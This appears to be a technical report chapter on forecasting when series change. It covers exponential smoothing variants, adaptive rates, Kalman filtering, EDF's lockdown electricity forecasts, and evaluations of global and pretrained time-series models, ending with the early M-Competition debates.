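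Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a damped version of exponential smoothing for trends that are unlikely to last. It multiplies the trend by a damping factor again for each further week ahead. With a factor of 0.9, the forecasts rise by 2.7 units in the first week, 2.4 in the second and 2.2 in the third, and eventually level off at 133.

*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) interprets the damping factor as the probability that a trend continues for another period. With a factor of 0.9, a trend lasts ten periods on average. Nobody knows when it will end, so the best forecast averages over the possible end dates, which makes the forecast trend fade gradually.

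Gardner and McKenzie fitted the method to 3,003 series from an earlier forecasting competition. The best-fitting damping factor was between 0 and 1 in 84% of the series when they took the starting level and trend from the first five observations, and in 70% when they used all the fitting data. Even a factor of 0.99 counts as damping, so these shares probably overstate how often trends faded noticeably. Simple exponential smoothing with no trend fitted best in less than 1% of the series.

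The Holt–Winters method adds a seasonal figure for each month, either as a number of units or as a percentage of the level. It adapts slowly to changes in the seasonal pattern because it updates each month's figure only once a year. Suppose a retailer moves its main promotion from December to November. If each update closes a fifth of the gap between the old figure and the seasonal effect just observed, the forecasts will reflect only about half of the change after three years.

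Products that sell only occasionally need a different method. If a spare part sells six units every third week, simple exponential smoothing forecasts too much just after a sale and too little just before the next. Croston's method, published in 1972, separately smooths the size of each sale and the time between sales, then divides the first by the second, which gives two units a week here. Gardner reports a study of 11,203 repair parts held by the Royal Air Force. Its results, extrapolated to the entire inventory, implied that simple exponential smoothing would require £285 million (13.6%) more stock than a corrected version of Croston's method.

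But Croston's method updates its estimates only when a sale occurs. If the only customer for the part leaves, the forecast stays at two units a week until someone notices.

### Tracking signals and adaptive rates

A company with thousands of products can't inspect every forecast by hand, but it can use a tracking signal to flag forecasts whose errors stop cancelling out. One common version divides the exponentially smoothed error by the exponentially smoothed absolute error. The ratio stays near zero while positive and negative errors balance, and approaches 1 or −1 when the errors all have the same sign.

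It is hard to know how often such alarms will be false. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found that published alarm limits can produce false-alarm rates substantially different from the stated rates. Gardner left tracking signals out of the 2006 review because they had disappeared from the research literature.

Trigg and Leach proposed using the size of this ratio as α, so that forecasts adapt faster when errors become one-sided. The table compares their method with a fixed α of 0.1, leaving out random noise. The level starts at 100 and the smoothed absolute error at 8, and the weight used to smooth the errors is 0.2. Sales jump to 130 in both cases, then stay there in one and return to 100 after one week in the other.

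| Weeks of sales since the change began | Lasting jump, adaptive α | Lasting jump, α = 0.1 | One-week jump, adaptive α | One-week jump, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 too low | 27.0 too low | 14.5 too high | 3.0 too high |
| 2 | 6.1 too low | 24.3 too low | 12.4 too high | 2.7 too high |
| 3 | 2.1 too low | 21.9 too low | 11.4 too high | 2.4 too high |

The adaptive method responds much better to the lasting jump, but it overreacts to the one-week jump and then recovers slowly. The negative errors after that week cancel the earlier positive error in the ratio, so α falls while the forecast still needs correcting.

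The method also reacts to noise when nothing has changed. Errors of the same sign sometimes occur in a row by chance, and with a smoothing weight of 0.2 these runs keep α at about a third on average. For a shop with a constant mean, a fixed α that high would raise the MSFE from 100 to 120.

In his 1985 review, Gardner found no credible evidence in favour of any adaptive method, and later results were mixed. Mentzer and Gomes set the α for the level equal to the latest absolute percentage error. Their method gave the best results reported up to 2006 on data from one forecasting competition, but was the worst exponential smoothing method tested on data from another. Gardner could not explain the difference. In a study of 967 products at an electronics distributor, simple exponential smoothing with a fixed α led to lower costs than an adaptive version for items with margins above 10%.

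The exception, according to Gardner, is Taylor's *Smooth Transition Exponential Smoothing* (2004). It makes α a function of a chosen variable, such as the latest squared error, and estimates the function from the history. After a large error, α rises if large errors in the history usually signalled lasting changes, and falls if they were usually one-offs. In 25,704 one-month-ahead forecasts for 1,428 series, the method had a significantly lower average percentage error than the alternatives. But it can still adjust α wrongly when a new kind of change occurs, because the function is based on what usually followed large errors in the past.

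Trigg and Leach's method is still available in business software, as Infor's *Adaptive-response-rate single exponential smoothing (Trigg & Leach)* shows. The user sets the weight used to smooth the errors, and the software calculates α.

### Letting coefficients change: the Kalman filter

The Kalman filter also recalculates α after every observation, but it bases α on how uncertain the level is. It uses a state-space model, in which one equation links the observations to hidden quantities, such as the level, and another describes how those quantities change. Muth's random walk with noise is a simple example.

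Suppose the noise in the shop's sales has a variance of 100 and the level's weekly changes have a variance of 25. Let P be the variance of the estimated level before this week's sales arrive. Each week, the filter does the following:

- It calculates the gain, P/(P + 100), and adds that fraction of the forecast error to the level.
- It multiplies P by (1 − gain), because the new observation has made the level more certain.
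- It adds 25 to P, because the level may move before next week.

If P starts at 100, the gain is 0.50 in the first week, 0.43 in the second and 0.40 in the third. It then settles at 0.39, which is Muth's α for a q of 0.25. The filter therefore becomes simple exponential smoothing after a few weeks, but it adjusts faster to new observations at the beginning, when the forecaster knows little about the product.

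The filter is more useful when a model has several coefficients. For example, the shop expects to sell 100 units in an ordinary week and 40 more with a discount. In a discount week it sells 120, which is 20 fewer than forecast. The level may have fallen, or customers may have become less interested in discounts, so the filter divides the error according to how uncertain each estimate is. If the variance is 25 for the level, 75 for the discount effect and 100 for the noise, and the two estimates are uncorrelated, the filter lowers the level by 25/200 of the error, or 2.5 units, and the discount effect by 75/200, or 7.5 units. It treats the remaining half of the error as noise.

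Each coefficient can also change at its own speed, whereas an estimation window applies the same cut-off to all of them. But the forecaster has to choose a variance for each coefficient's changes. A week without a discount provides no direct information about the discount effect, so a shop that rarely offers discounts will be slow to notice that customers respond to them differently.

### Weighting several forecasts by their recent errors

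A forecaster can instead run several models and give more weight to those that have recently been accurate. One rule makes each model's weight inversely proportional to its average squared error over the last ten weeks.

Suppose the shop combines the fitted AR(1) model with the naive forecast. Before the shift, their average squared errors are about 100 and 133, so the AR(1) model gets 57% of the weight. After the shift has settled, the AR(1) model's average squared error is 325. Its weight falls to about 38% after five weeks of such errors and 29% after ten. A shorter averaging period would move the weights faster, but chance would affect them more.

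Combining forecasts can help even when one of them is poor. If one is 10 units too high and another is 20 too low, giving two-thirds of the weight to the first and one-third to the second removes the error.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

France's first Covid-19 lockdown tested these methods on a sudden and very large change. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, who worked for EDF, the country's main electricity provider, describe the test in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020). EDF's leading forecasting tool was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds together smooth curves for influences such as temperature and time of year. It also used demand on the previous day and in the previous week. Its forecasts were normally off by around 1%, but in the first weeks of lockdown they were off by about 5%, and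 experts had to correct them by hand.

Obst and colleagues fitted the GAM to data from January 2012 to August 2019. To adapt it, they left its curves unchanged but multiplied each by a coefficient that the Kalman filter could update. This left only ten coefficients to adjust for each half-hour of the day. One version treated the coefficients as constant and kept refining the estimates of them, while another let them drift over time. Further versions used the date of the lockdown, greatly increasing the uncertainty of every coefficient on that day.

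The table shows the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the error as a percentage of actual demand.

| Method | 1 September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| GAM, not updated | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| GAM with an ARIMA model of its errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| GAM refitted with exponentially declining weights | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
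| Kalman filter, constant coefficients | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| Kalman filter, drifting coefficients | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Constant coefficients, lockdown date added | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| Drifting coefficients, lockdown date added | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Updating the model didn't help much by itself. With constant coefficients, the filter gave nearly the same weight to each of several thousand days, so a month of lockdown hardly changed its estimates. Letting the coefficients drift reduced the first month's error by a quarter compared with the original GAM, and adding the lockdown date reduced it by 43%. Once the date was included, letting the coefficients drift as well made almost no difference.

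Obst and colleagues also adjusted the GAM's coefficients directly, and the changes show what had gone wrong. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the rise from Sunday to Monday. During lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday, so the coefficient linking Monday's demand to Sunday's fell sharply and the one linking Saturday's to Friday's rose.

The weighted combination used an algorithm that gives more weight to forecasts that would have improved its past results. One of its forecasts came from a version of the GAM that treated every day as a Saturday. That version's error in the first month was 6.09%, worse than the ordinary GAM's, but its forecasts were too low while most of the others were too high. Including it reduced the combination's error from 3.01%, which was worse than the best single method, to 2.54%. The researchers added it partly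 because they had seen that lockdown days looked like Saturdays, so the lower error benefits from some hindsight.

All the methods also used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so their forecasts would have been less accurate in real use. This keeps errors in weather forecasts from affecting the comparison between methods. A later competition on post-Covid electricity demand provided a further test.

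Information from abroad helped most at first. Italy had locked down a week before France, and Obst and colleagues applied the changes in Italian demand to the French model. Over the first two days, the adjusted model's root mean squared error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the ordinary GAM and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with drifting coefficients and the lockdown date. The adjustment later became misleading because demand recovered faster in Italy than in France. From mid-April, the adjusted model's error was 6.09%, almost twice that of the model that was never updated.

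### Estimating the speed of change from the past

All of these methods need a setting for how fast to adapt, and forecasters usually estimate it from past data. Obst and colleagues chose the speed at which their coefficients could drift using data from before September 2019, which included nothing like a lockdown. That speed suited ordinary changes in demand but was much too slow in March 2020.

The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its history is calm, the best-fitting α may be 0.1. After a jump of 30 units, the forecast then takes 17 weeks to come within 5 units of the new level, compared with 4 weeks for an α of 0.39. If the history contains one large shift, the estimated α may be too high for the calm period that follows, as probably happened in the SynForecast experiment.

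Short histories also give imprecise estimates of α. If the true value is 0.39, the standard error is roughly 0.16 with 25 weeks of data and 0.08 with 100. After 25 weeks, the shop can hardly tell whether the latest observation should get a tenth of the weight or two-thirds.

Re-estimating α for every forecast helps to some extent. Gardner reports that in a study of 261 telecommunications series, this was more accurate than estimating α once or choosing it arbitrarily, but those series were unusually regular. After a sudden change, a few new observations have little effect on an estimate based on years of data. Giving recent weeks more weight would make the estimate adjust faster, but the forecaster would have to choose how much more. During the lockdown, Obst and colleagues used a fixed rate of decline for their exponential weights, because earlier work had shown that updating it continuously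 could make the model unstable.

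## Borrowing history from other series: global models and pretrained forecasters

If a shop sells 100 products but has only 25 weeks of sales for each, a model trained on all of them has 2,500 observations.

### One model for many products

A local model has separate coefficients for each series, while a global model has one set for all of them. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) uses θᵢ for the parameters of the local model for product i and Θ for the global model's single set, which the forecaster estimates from every product's history together.

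The forecaster first puts the products on a common scale, for example by dividing each product's weekly sales by its average. A week of 1,100 units for a product that averages 1,000 and a week of 22 units for a product that averages 20 both become 1.1. Without this step, errors on the biggest sellers would dominate the fit.

Suppose that all 100 products follow AR(1) processes with φ = 0.8. With 25 weeks of sales, the standard error of the estimate of φ is 0.12 for one product and 0.012 for all 100 pooled, if their shocks are independent. The shocks usually aren't independent, because a holiday or a week of bad weather affects the whole shop. If the shocks of any two products have a correlation of 0.3, the pooled standard error is 0.038, about the same as for ten products with independent shocks.

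Sharing a coefficient also causes errors when the products differ. If their true values of φ vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the shared estimate is typically off by about 0.2 for any one product, which is worse than the error of 0.12 from using that product's data alone. Pooling helps when the products differ by less than the standard error of a single product's estimate. That standard error falls to 0.06 after 100 weeks, so pooling becomes less useful as a product accumulates data.

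Most global models are more flexible than this. They are usually neural networks or gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees. Their inputs include recent sales, calendar dates and the product's category. Such a model can treat steady and erratic sellers differently because their recent histories differ. Zanotti cites theoretical work by Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman showing that global models can match local ones even when the series are not similar. Almost all the leading entries in M5, a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, used global models.

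A global model can also learn about breaks that a given product has never had. One product's history may not contain a packaging change, but 100 histories probably contain several, so the model can learn how sales usually develop after a jump. The other products help much less when a change is new to all of them, as the 2020 lockdowns were.

### How often a global model needs retraining

Many companies retrain their global models whenever new data arrive. To find out whether this is necessary, Zanotti tested up to ten models on two retail datasets. One contained daily sales for 28,298 combinations of Walmart product and store, and the other contained weekly sales of 15,053 products from 46 mostly online retailers. The schedules tested ranged from weekly retraining to none over a test year.

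Retraining made little difference to point forecasts. Models that Zanotti never retrained lost less than 5% of their accuracy, except for CatBoost, a tree-based model. On the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy. Forecasts of the range of possible sales were more sensitive to retraining. On the Walmart data, they became less accurate for every model as the time between retrainings grew. Zanotti built these ranges from each model's errors in an earlier validation period, so they may have become outdated sooner than the point forecasts.

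These models are less rigid than an AR(1) model that nobody refits. The forecaster keeps supplying the latest sales and recent averages as inputs, so the forecasts can follow a new level even though the coefficients are a year old. Zanotti also notes that demand in both datasets was stable, without marked trends or drift. The results therefore support infrequent retraining in calm periods, but they don't show how long a global model stays accurate after customers or suppliers change.

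### Forecasting without fitting anything

A time-series foundation model extends pooling to series from many different fields. Its developers train a large neural network once, on a vast collection of series, and users then apply it to their own data without refitting it, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. A typical forecast involves four steps:

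- The user supplies the latest observations of the series, known as the context. It may contain 512 values or several thousand.
- The model subtracts the context's mean and divides by its standard deviation.
- The network predicts the following values on this normalised scale, usually as a set of quantiles.
- The model reverses the normalisation to return to the original units.

The designs differ mainly in how they feed numbers to the network. Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that the original Chronos sorts values into bins and predicts the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM and Moirai group consecutive observations into short patches.

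Normalisation has a useful consequence after a level shift. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, prove that any model of this form satisfies:

f(ax + b) = a·f(x) + b

Here x is the context, f(x) is the forecast, a is any positive number and b is any number. Suppose a shop's sales have risen by 30 units and the context contains only weeks after the rise. The normalised context is the same as it would have been at the old level, so the forecast is exactly 30 units higher and the shift causes no bias. After the same rise, the AR(1) model with an outdated mean forecast 15 units too low.

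The formula doesn't help while the context still includes weeks from before the shift. With weekly data, 512 observations cover almost ten years, so most contexts will contain a break. The network then has to infer from the shape of the data whether the latest weeks represent a new level or a temporary rise.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that a transformer, the type of network behind most pretrained forecasters, can in principle detect a change within its context and adapt to it. The proof doesn't establish that the available models have learned to do so. Giving pretrained models information about the date of a change improved their forecasts of infectious diseases, and of financial volatility around the US central bank's interest-rate announcements, without retraining.

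*CLOUDADV* (2026), a paper on choosing the size of cloud servers, argues that a zero-shot model doesn't need retraining when the workload changes, because it has no fitted parameters to become stale. None of the model's parameters are fitted to the user's own series, but its weights are fixed and reflect how the series in the training collection usually continued. The table compares what each approach assumes.

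| Approach | Fixed between refits | Updated with new data | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) model of one product | The mean and φ | The last observation | That product's mean and φ |
| Global model | Coefficients shared by all products | Recent sales and other inputs | How products like these respond to recent sales, prices and seasons |
| Pretrained forecaster | The network's weights | The whole context, including its level and scale | How patterns like the one in the context usually continue |

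### How accurate pretrained models are

Pretrained models outperform the statistical methods by a wide margin on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark. Chen and Wang compare results published on 14 July 2026 for the same 97 tasks. The score measures the error of a set of predicted quantiles relative to that of the seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better.

| Method | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | Statistical | 1.000 |
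| Automatic ARIMA | Statistical | 0.912 |
| DeepAR | Neural network trained for the task | 0.853 |
| DLinear | Neural network trained for the task | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS | Neural network trained for the task | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.485 |

Chronos-2's score is 41% lower than N-BEATS's, the best of the other methods. The score covers the whole range of predicted outcomes, so Chronos-2's lead may come partly from better estimates of uncertainty.

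In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six pretrained models on three series. Two were recent enough that the models should not have seen them: two hours of second-by-second vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, and 17 months of hourly electricity demand in Poland. The third was the price of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The table shows sMAPE in percent.

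| Series and horizon | Best pretrained models | ARIMA | Best other simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 10 seconds | 17 | 22 | – |
| Traffic, 30 minutes | 28 | Over 65 | Over 35 (average of the context) |
| Electricity, 12 hours | 3.9 | 14 | 13 (average of the context) |
| Electricity, 28 days | 6.4 | 19 | – |
| SPY, 1 day | 0.80 | – | 0.79 (random walk with drift) |
| SPY, 252 days | 8.3 | 9.7 | 9.7 (random walk with drift) |

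The pretrained models' advantage is largest for electricity, which follows strong daily and weekly cycles. This advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because Michael and colleagues used an ARIMA model of fixed order and no seasonal naive forecast. The pretrained models were no better than a random walk at forecasting share prices one day ahead.

More context usually reduced error, up to a point. On the electricity data, Chronos-2's error fell from 6.7% with 120 hours of context to 4.4% with 624. On the traffic data, TimesFM's error fell from 36% to 21% as the context grew from 180 to 1,260 seconds, then rose slightly to 22.5% at 2,460. Users of pretrained models therefore still have to decide how much history to include.

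Some accurate models were badly overconfident. In traffic forecasts over a 30-minute horizon, TimesFM's 80% intervals contained only about 7% of the outcomes and Moirai's about 24%, while those of Chronos-2 and TiRex, another pretrained model, contained close to 80%. The recording was long enough for only two test windows at this horizon, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but intervals also got worse at long horizons on the other series.

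### Test data in the training collection

Benchmark scores may overstate accuracy if the models were trained on the test data. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, distinguish direct leakage, where the training collection included the test series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included a closely related series. For example, two rain gauges a few miles apart record many of the same storms.

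Yang and colleagues measured direct leakage by matching 299 stretches of American rainfall records, value by value, to the files used to train Chronos. They compared Chronos's accuracy on these stretches with its accuracy on 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files. The gauges in the files were slightly harder to forecast. After allowing for this, Yang and colleagues estimated that having seen a gauge's own record was associated with an improvement of at most 5.2%, or at most 5.7% when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same weather.

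The effect is small, probably because Chronos saw each day of these records only about once in training. Yang and colleagues planted copies of series in the training data of several models. Most of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures to forecast those series measurably better, and Moirai showed no effect even after 320. An advantage of 5% would not account for the gaps on GIFT-Eval, but the 5% figure comes from only one kind of data and one family of models.

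Indirect leakage matters more when testing how models cope with change. If the training collection includes series from spring 2020, a model tested on a different series from the same months may already have learned the effects of a lockdown. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says the size of this effect is largely unknown and calls for tests that use only data from after the training period. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which including related series from the same period changed a small network's error by about 12% on average.

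Newer test data bring a different problem, because they may be easier or harder to forecast for unrelated reasons. In the rainfall study, records from 2024 onward were easier to forecast than the old ones, and the gap was about twice the difference that Yang and colleagues wanted to measure. But in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), the accuracy of two pretrained forecasters changed by less than 2% between test periods before and after June 2024. According to the models' documentation, neither had trained on data from either period.

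Researchers are also developing ways to detect leakage when a company doesn't publish its training data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) examines how a model adapts during brief further training on a dataset. Across six models and 187 datasets, this gave a stronger signal of leakage than simpler checks. But a similar signal did not separate the two groups of rain gauges.

### Corrupted records

A model can do well on average and still fail when the process changes. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on six datasets of energy use, electricity demand and weather. They inserted a fault into the part of a clean history that mattered most for the forecast, then compared the errors with and without it. Two of their four types of fault were temporary events, such as a spike recorded at the wrong time. The other two made the recent data appear to come from a different process. One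 changed the level, trend, seasonal pattern and volatility, and deleted blocks of data around the change. In the other, a faulty sensor distorted the readings of related sensors.

The temporary events raised each model's typical error by 18% at most, but the apparent changes of process caused enormous errors. The errors in the table are averages over all four types of fault, and the robustness ratio is the error with faults divided by the error without them. Zhao and colleagues calculated the ratio for each dataset and then averaged the results, so it differs from the ratio of the two error columns.

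| Model | MSFE, clean data | MSFE, faulty data | Robustness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.044 | 126.7 | 123 |
| Naive forecast | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 1.07 |

The three pretrained models had the worst robustness ratios of the 21 models. Zhao and colleagues describe them as top-tier on clean data, but this is clearly true only of TimesFM, which had the second-lowest squared error. Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th. The robustness ranking also depends on the measure. When Zhao and colleagues used each model's median percentage increase in error, the iTransformer network came last and Moirai was 10th.

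The test always measured forecasts against the original, clean series. The recent data could suggest a new level, but the series then continued as before, so the test's design favored models that ignored the apparent change. The naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation, had an error almost as large as those of the pretrained models. The LSTM, an older type of neural network, scored well because its forecasts hardly responded to the faults, but on clean data its error was 63% higher than that of N-BEATS.

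Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models fail because they rely on patterns learned in training, such as smoothness and regular cycles, and can't adapt when the data don't follow them. The naive forecast's result suggests a simpler explanation for much of the lost accuracy, which is that the models based their forecasts on the false level.

### Real changes in traffic

Bishi and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM on changes that continued into the forecast period. They used road traffic data from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego, and compared weekdays with weekends, peak with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another. They measured how far apart the two sets of readings in each pair were using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between corresponding readings when both sets are sorted from lowest to highest.

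The table shows how much Chronos-2's mean absolute error changed. TimesFM's results were similar, except that its error rose by only 8% on San Diego weekends.

| Area | Weekends | Off-peak hours | Other sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −1.5% | −28% | +19% |
| Bay Area | −51% | −53% | −20% |
| San Diego | +29% | −34% | −26% |

In seven of the nine comparisons, neither model became less accurate. The size of the shift didn't predict how much accuracy fell. The 29% increase in error occurred at the smallest distance of the three San Diego comparisons, 55 vehicles per 15 minutes, whereas the off-peak hours had a distance of 142 and lower errors. Normalisation helps explain this, because the distance mostly reflects differences in level, which the model removes before forecasting.

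Many of the improvements also occurred because quiet roads are easier to predict. When Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to a historical average for each setting, they found no relationship between the size of the shift and the loss of accuracy. San Diego weekends still showed the largest loss, but the Los Angeles sensors no longer counted as a failure.

The problem in San Diego was a change in the daily pattern, which normalisation can't remove. Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. Its 128-hour context was shorter than a week, so forecasts for Saturday drew mostly on weekdays, while those for Sunday could draw on Saturday. This probably explains much of the difference.

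| Method on San Diego weekends | Mean absolute error (vehicles per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, trained on all days | 16.2 |
| Historical average | 21.6 |
| TimesFM | 23.8 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on weekdays only | 24.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 26.1 |
| Chronos-2, adapted to each context | 27.8 |

Graph WaveNet, a neural network trained on these sensors, did best when its training data included weekends. Trained only on weekdays, it was no better than TimesFM. Adjusting Chronos-2 to each context made it worse, and shortening the context to 48 hours changed its weekend error by only about 3%. Bishi and colleagues fixed the problem much more simply, by using the historical average on weekends, which are known in advance from the calendar, and Chronos-2 on other days.

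### Why the two tests disagree

The same normalisation can account for much of both results. Suppose a shop's records show sales rising from 100 to 130, and the context contains only the higher figures. Leaving out random noise, the errors are:

| Model | Sales really are 130 | The records are wrong and sales are still 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalises each context | 0 | 30 too high |
| Keeps the old level | 30 too low | 0 |

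The traffic study covers the first case and TS-Fault the second. A forecaster who sees only the sales figures can't tell these cases apart, just as they can't with an unusual figure at the forecast origin. The traffic study is more relevant to a business whose customers change often but whose records are reliable, and TS-Fault to one with unreliable sensors or frequent recording errors. The faults in TS-Fault were also very large. Even at the mildest of five settings, TimesFM's average squared error was 12.3, about 24 times its error on clean data.

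Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), who also worked on TS-Fault, make a broader case for this kind of test in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*. They argue that average accuracy on past data is a poor guide to how a model will perform during events such as Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021. Record heating demand, frozen power stations and sensor outages together caused days of blackouts. They also point out that a fault created at the time of the test cannot have been in a model's training data, even if the underlying series was. Their proposed framework can change the future as well as the history, which would test for real breaks, but TS-Fault changes only the history.

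### Simple patterns and leading indicators

Pretrained models also make mistakes on series with no break. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, another pretrained model, on artificial series from 28 simple processes, such as straight lines, waves and random walks. All three models' forecasts of trends and cycles were biased toward the historical mean, and all three underestimated exponential growth.

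If a product's sales grow by a fixed percentage each week, such forecasts will repeatedly be too low. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it removes the level and scale of the context but not the curve. Further training on exponential series cut Chronos-2's error on them by more than half, so a model can learn the pattern despite normalisation. But when Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained the model on all 28 processes together, it improved only slightly overall, becoming more accurate on some patterns and less accurate on others.

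The models also made little use of leading indicators. In one test, a second series contained the exact future values of a random walk, yet Chronos-2's error barely changed. Ghoroghchian and colleagues then tested the models on real data from two gauges on the Delaware River, where changes in the water level take about 14 hours to travel from one to the other. Adding the upstream gauge reduced the MASE of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, from 8.82 to 6.69. Chronos-2's fell only from 7.16 to 6.74, which left the two models about equally accurate.

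A pretrained model that pays little attention to outside information, such as a customer's order book, will react only when sales themselves change.

### When the series has only a few dozen observations

Pretraining should be most valuable for a series with very little history. In an experiment separate from their level-shift simulations, Sprangers and colleagues tested this on data from M4, an earlier forecasting contest. They trained two small models, the neural network NHITS and the gradient-boosted tree model LightGBM, only on artificial series. They compared these with the same models trained on the M4 series, with NHITS trained on both artificial and M4 series, and with two statistical methods.

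A statistical method had the lowest error in nine of the ten combinations of data frequency and history length. The table shows the MASE for four of the five frequencies. AutoETS is an exponential smoothing model chosen automatically, and "best learned" is the most accurate version of either small model.

| Frequency | Short history | AutoETS, short | Best learned, short | AutoETS, full | Best learned, full |
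|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 28 days | 1.229 | 1.390 | 1.205 | 1.150 |
| Weekly | 104 weeks | 0.723 | 0.777 | 0.572 | 0.581 |
| Monthly | 36 months | 1.152 | 1.410 | 0.953 | 1.149 |
| Quarterly | 16 quarters | 1.243 | 1.695 | 1.161 | 1.552 |

For hourly data, the fifth frequency, the seasonal naive forecast was best at both history lengths. A learned model won only on daily data with the full history, by a margin that chance could explain.

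Pretraining helped NHITS when data were scarce. With the shortest daily, monthly and quarterly histories, the version pretrained on artificial series had errors 26% to 34% lower than the version trained on the M4 series. With the full history, the pretrained version's errors were 7% to 17% higher at every frequency except hourly, where they were several times as high. Except on hourly data, the advantage of pretraining disappeared somewhere between 84 and 317 observations. With short histories, fine-tuning (continuing to train the pretrained model on the target data) raised the error by 26% to 45% on daily, monthly and quarterly data, because the model had too few observations to learn from.

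The pretrained models failed on hourly data partly because of their training collection. Real hourly series usually have a strong daily cycle, but few of the artificial training series did. Adding daily and weekly cycles reduced the models' errors by 43% to 63%. Normalisation also mattered. NHITS originally used the mean and standard deviation of the whole history, although its input covered only the latest 48 hours. Using the mean and standard deviation of those 48 hours instead lowered its error by 11% to 65%.

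These results don't contradict GIFT-Eval, because they come from far smaller models. Chronos-2 has about 700 times as many parameters as this version of NHITS and can use up to 8,192 past observations, whereas NHITS used between 8 and 48. Sprangers and colleagues also trained their models for a fixed number of steps without tuning them, which may have favoured AutoETS. They developed the software that generated the artificial series, so they had no obvious reason to want the statistical methods to do better.

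The short histories were the last few dozen observations of long-established series. Sprangers and colleagues did not test whether either kind of model can forecast the rapid rise after launch or the long gaps between sales that are common in a new product's first weeks.

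## What forecasting competitions show

In a forecasting competition, everyone forecasts the same series, and the organisers compare the forecasts with outcomes they held back. Simple methods have often beaten ARIMA models in these contests. Most competitions don't record whether a series changed, so their results can't show whether the ARIMA models lost because the series were too unstable for models fitted to long histories.

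### Box–Jenkins against simpler methods

In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series. ARIMA models built by the Box–Jenkins method did worse than many simpler methods, and even the naive forecast did comparatively well. Five years earlier, Paul Newbold and Clive Granger had found the opposite, and critics said Makridakis got his result because he had a poor command of the method.

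The larger M-Competition, published in 1982, covered 1,001 series and forecasts up to 18 periods ahead. Specialists ran several of the methods. Allan Andersen, who did the Box–Jenkins analysis, forecast only a sample of 111 of the series. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) published objections from seven outside experts and replies from the competitors in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*.

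The competition used five measures of error, and no method won on all of them. Makridakis counted how often each method came first or second on the sample of 111. The three leaders were:

- Lewandowski's FORSYS, which flattens trends at long horizons
- Parzen's ARARMA, a relative of ARIMA
- Holt's exponential smoothing with a trend

Makridakis rated simple exponential smoothing of seasonally adjusted data the best overall method for forecasting one period ahead. The Box–Jenkins forecasts had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 10.3% at that horizon. It is only roughly true that simple methods won, since one of the three leading methods was an elaborate autoregressive one.

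Newbold objected that computers had produced most of the forecasts without anyone looking at the data. In his own comparisons, when an ARIMA model lost badly to exponential smoothing, an outlier had often led to the wrong choice of model. Robert Carbone, one of the competitors, replied that in a separate study, neither expertise in the Box–Jenkins method nor individual analysis of each series had improved accuracy.

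David Pack, a Box–Jenkins forecaster, objected that the competition used only one forecast origin per series, which leaves a lot to chance. Carbone and Andersen responded by moving the origin forward through the held-back data, which gave 1,528 forecasts one period ahead. The table compares the MAPE of the Box–Jenkins models with that of AEP, an automatic method.

| Series | Box–Jenkins, one origin | Box–Jenkins, many origins | AEP, one origin | AEP, many origins |
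|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Yearly | 7.2 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| Quarterly | 7.6 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 10.1 |
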